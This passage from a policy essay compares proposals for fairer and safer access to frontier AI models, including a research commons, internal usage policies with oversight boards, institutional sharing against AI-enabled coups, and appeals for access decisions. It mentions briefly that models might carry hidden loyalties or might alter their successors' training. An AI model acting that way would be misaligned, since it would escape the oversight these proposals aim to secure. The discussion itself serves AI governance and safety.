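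Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thinks this would make AI safer as well as fairer, because more independent researchers could find mistakes. He compares it to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made technical choices that let anyone build on it. But once an open protocol exists, anyone can use it for almost nothing, whereas somebody has to pay to train each new frontier model, which Konwinski himself estimates costs billions.

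He admits that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards ideas those companies overlook. That is plausible for new methods and safety research, but less so for work that requires a very large number of experiments, where private companies would keep their advantage.

The commons would also need access to the strongest models, which belong to the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. Researchers would still depend on Anthropic or OpenAI if those companies could withdraw access. A government could make access a condition of public contracts, or pay the commons to train its own open models. Open models would also help people outside laboratories, but attackers could use them too, and nobody could recall them once they were released.

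### Checks inside companies and between institutions

Apollo Research's 2025 report proposes internal usage policies that would set out who in a company may use which model, for what, and with which safeguards. For example, an engineer might be allowed to use the newest model for debugging but not to let it change the training of its successor. An oversight board would help ensure the company followed the policies. Together, the policies and the board would make it harder for an executive to quietly use a company model for private ends, because the company would have rules against it and records of who broke them.

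Such policies would take some research time, and engineers would probably complain about the paperwork. They could also make access more unequal within the company. If only twenty people could use the best model, other employees would know less about what it could do and would be less able to report abuse. A board made up of the chief executive's allies might approve that arrangement. The policies would work better if the board had outside members and if no executive could change the logs or secretly get an exemption.

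Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent institutions to guard against AI-enabled coups. For example, a legislature that oversees an army could have a model as good as the army's. Courts, auditors and safety researchers could have one too. They would use it to inspect systems for hidden loyalties, check legal arguments and notice when officials or executives acted unusually.

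The aim here is to prevent a relative advantage, so the institutions need models close enough to the army's or the company's to understand what that army or company is doing. These models don't all have to be the strongest in the world. The institutions also need people who know how to use them and enough computing power to run them. A committee with ten staff and a few thousand dollars of credits couldn't check an agency running a million AI agents.

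If more institutions had powerful models, spies would have more places to steal them from. Providing the model through the developer's own servers would reduce that danger, but the developer could then cut off an institution that was supposed to keep it in check. Buying from at least two competing companies would reduce the risk of losing access. Equal access might make no difference if one party controlled the government, the legislature and the auditors.

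Forethought's proposal could protect democracy without giving most people a better tool. A citizen would benefit if a court used AI to stop an illegal order, but would still have to use the public model for a job application.

### Published admission criteria and appeals

Companies and governments could at least make access to restricted models fairer by publishing their criteria, deciding by a deadline, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone independent. Anthropic already publishes many of its criteria for security work but offers no outside appeal, and the US government has not published any criteria for trusted partners.

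Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. The same principle could apply to decisions about who gets access to a model. A small security firm that met the published conditions could then challenge a refusal without worrying that the AI company would resent the complaint.

Appeals would have to be fast. Mythos Preview kept its lead over open-weight models for less than five months, so an applicant who won an appeal after six months would have gained very little. A panel would probably need to decide within two or three weeks, and applicants might need access to a limited version in the meantime.

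Detailed criteria would also help dishonest applicants, who could create a company with the right documents. Some evidence against an applicant may have to stay secret, which makes it harder for the applicant to answer. A panel with security clearance could examine that evidence without disclosing it. But even a fair procedure favours organisations with lawyers and compliance staff, and it does not create more places. If an AI company had computing power for only 50 customers, it would still have to reject the other applicants, although they would know more about why.

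The table compares what each proposal would do to the three privileged groups.

| Proposal | AI company staff | Governments with early access | Approved customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Delays use in AI research | No limit | No limit unless they build frontier models |
| Patel's release requirement | Delays use in AI research until 90 days after release | No direct limit | Probably shortens their head start |
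| Howard's rule | Stops the leader using its best model for frontier research | No limit | Ends their exclusive access |
| Konwinski's commons | No limit, but more competition | No limit | No limit |
| Apollo's policies and board | Limits who uses a model and for what | No limit | No limit |
| Forethought's sharing | Ends exclusive control by a few leaders | Gives other institutions the means to check them | No direct limit |
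| Published criteria and appeals | Limits their power to choose customers | Limits their power to choose partners | Makes them qualify openly |

Most of the proposals would still let government agencies use a model before everyone else. American states can regulate the companies, but only a federal law could tell the NSA how to use a preview, and Congress might use such a law to override the states' own rules. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes overriding most state safety rules and thinks federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a voluntary federal scheme, companies would lose some of their few duties on internal use, and agencies with early access to models would still have no published limits on how they use those models.
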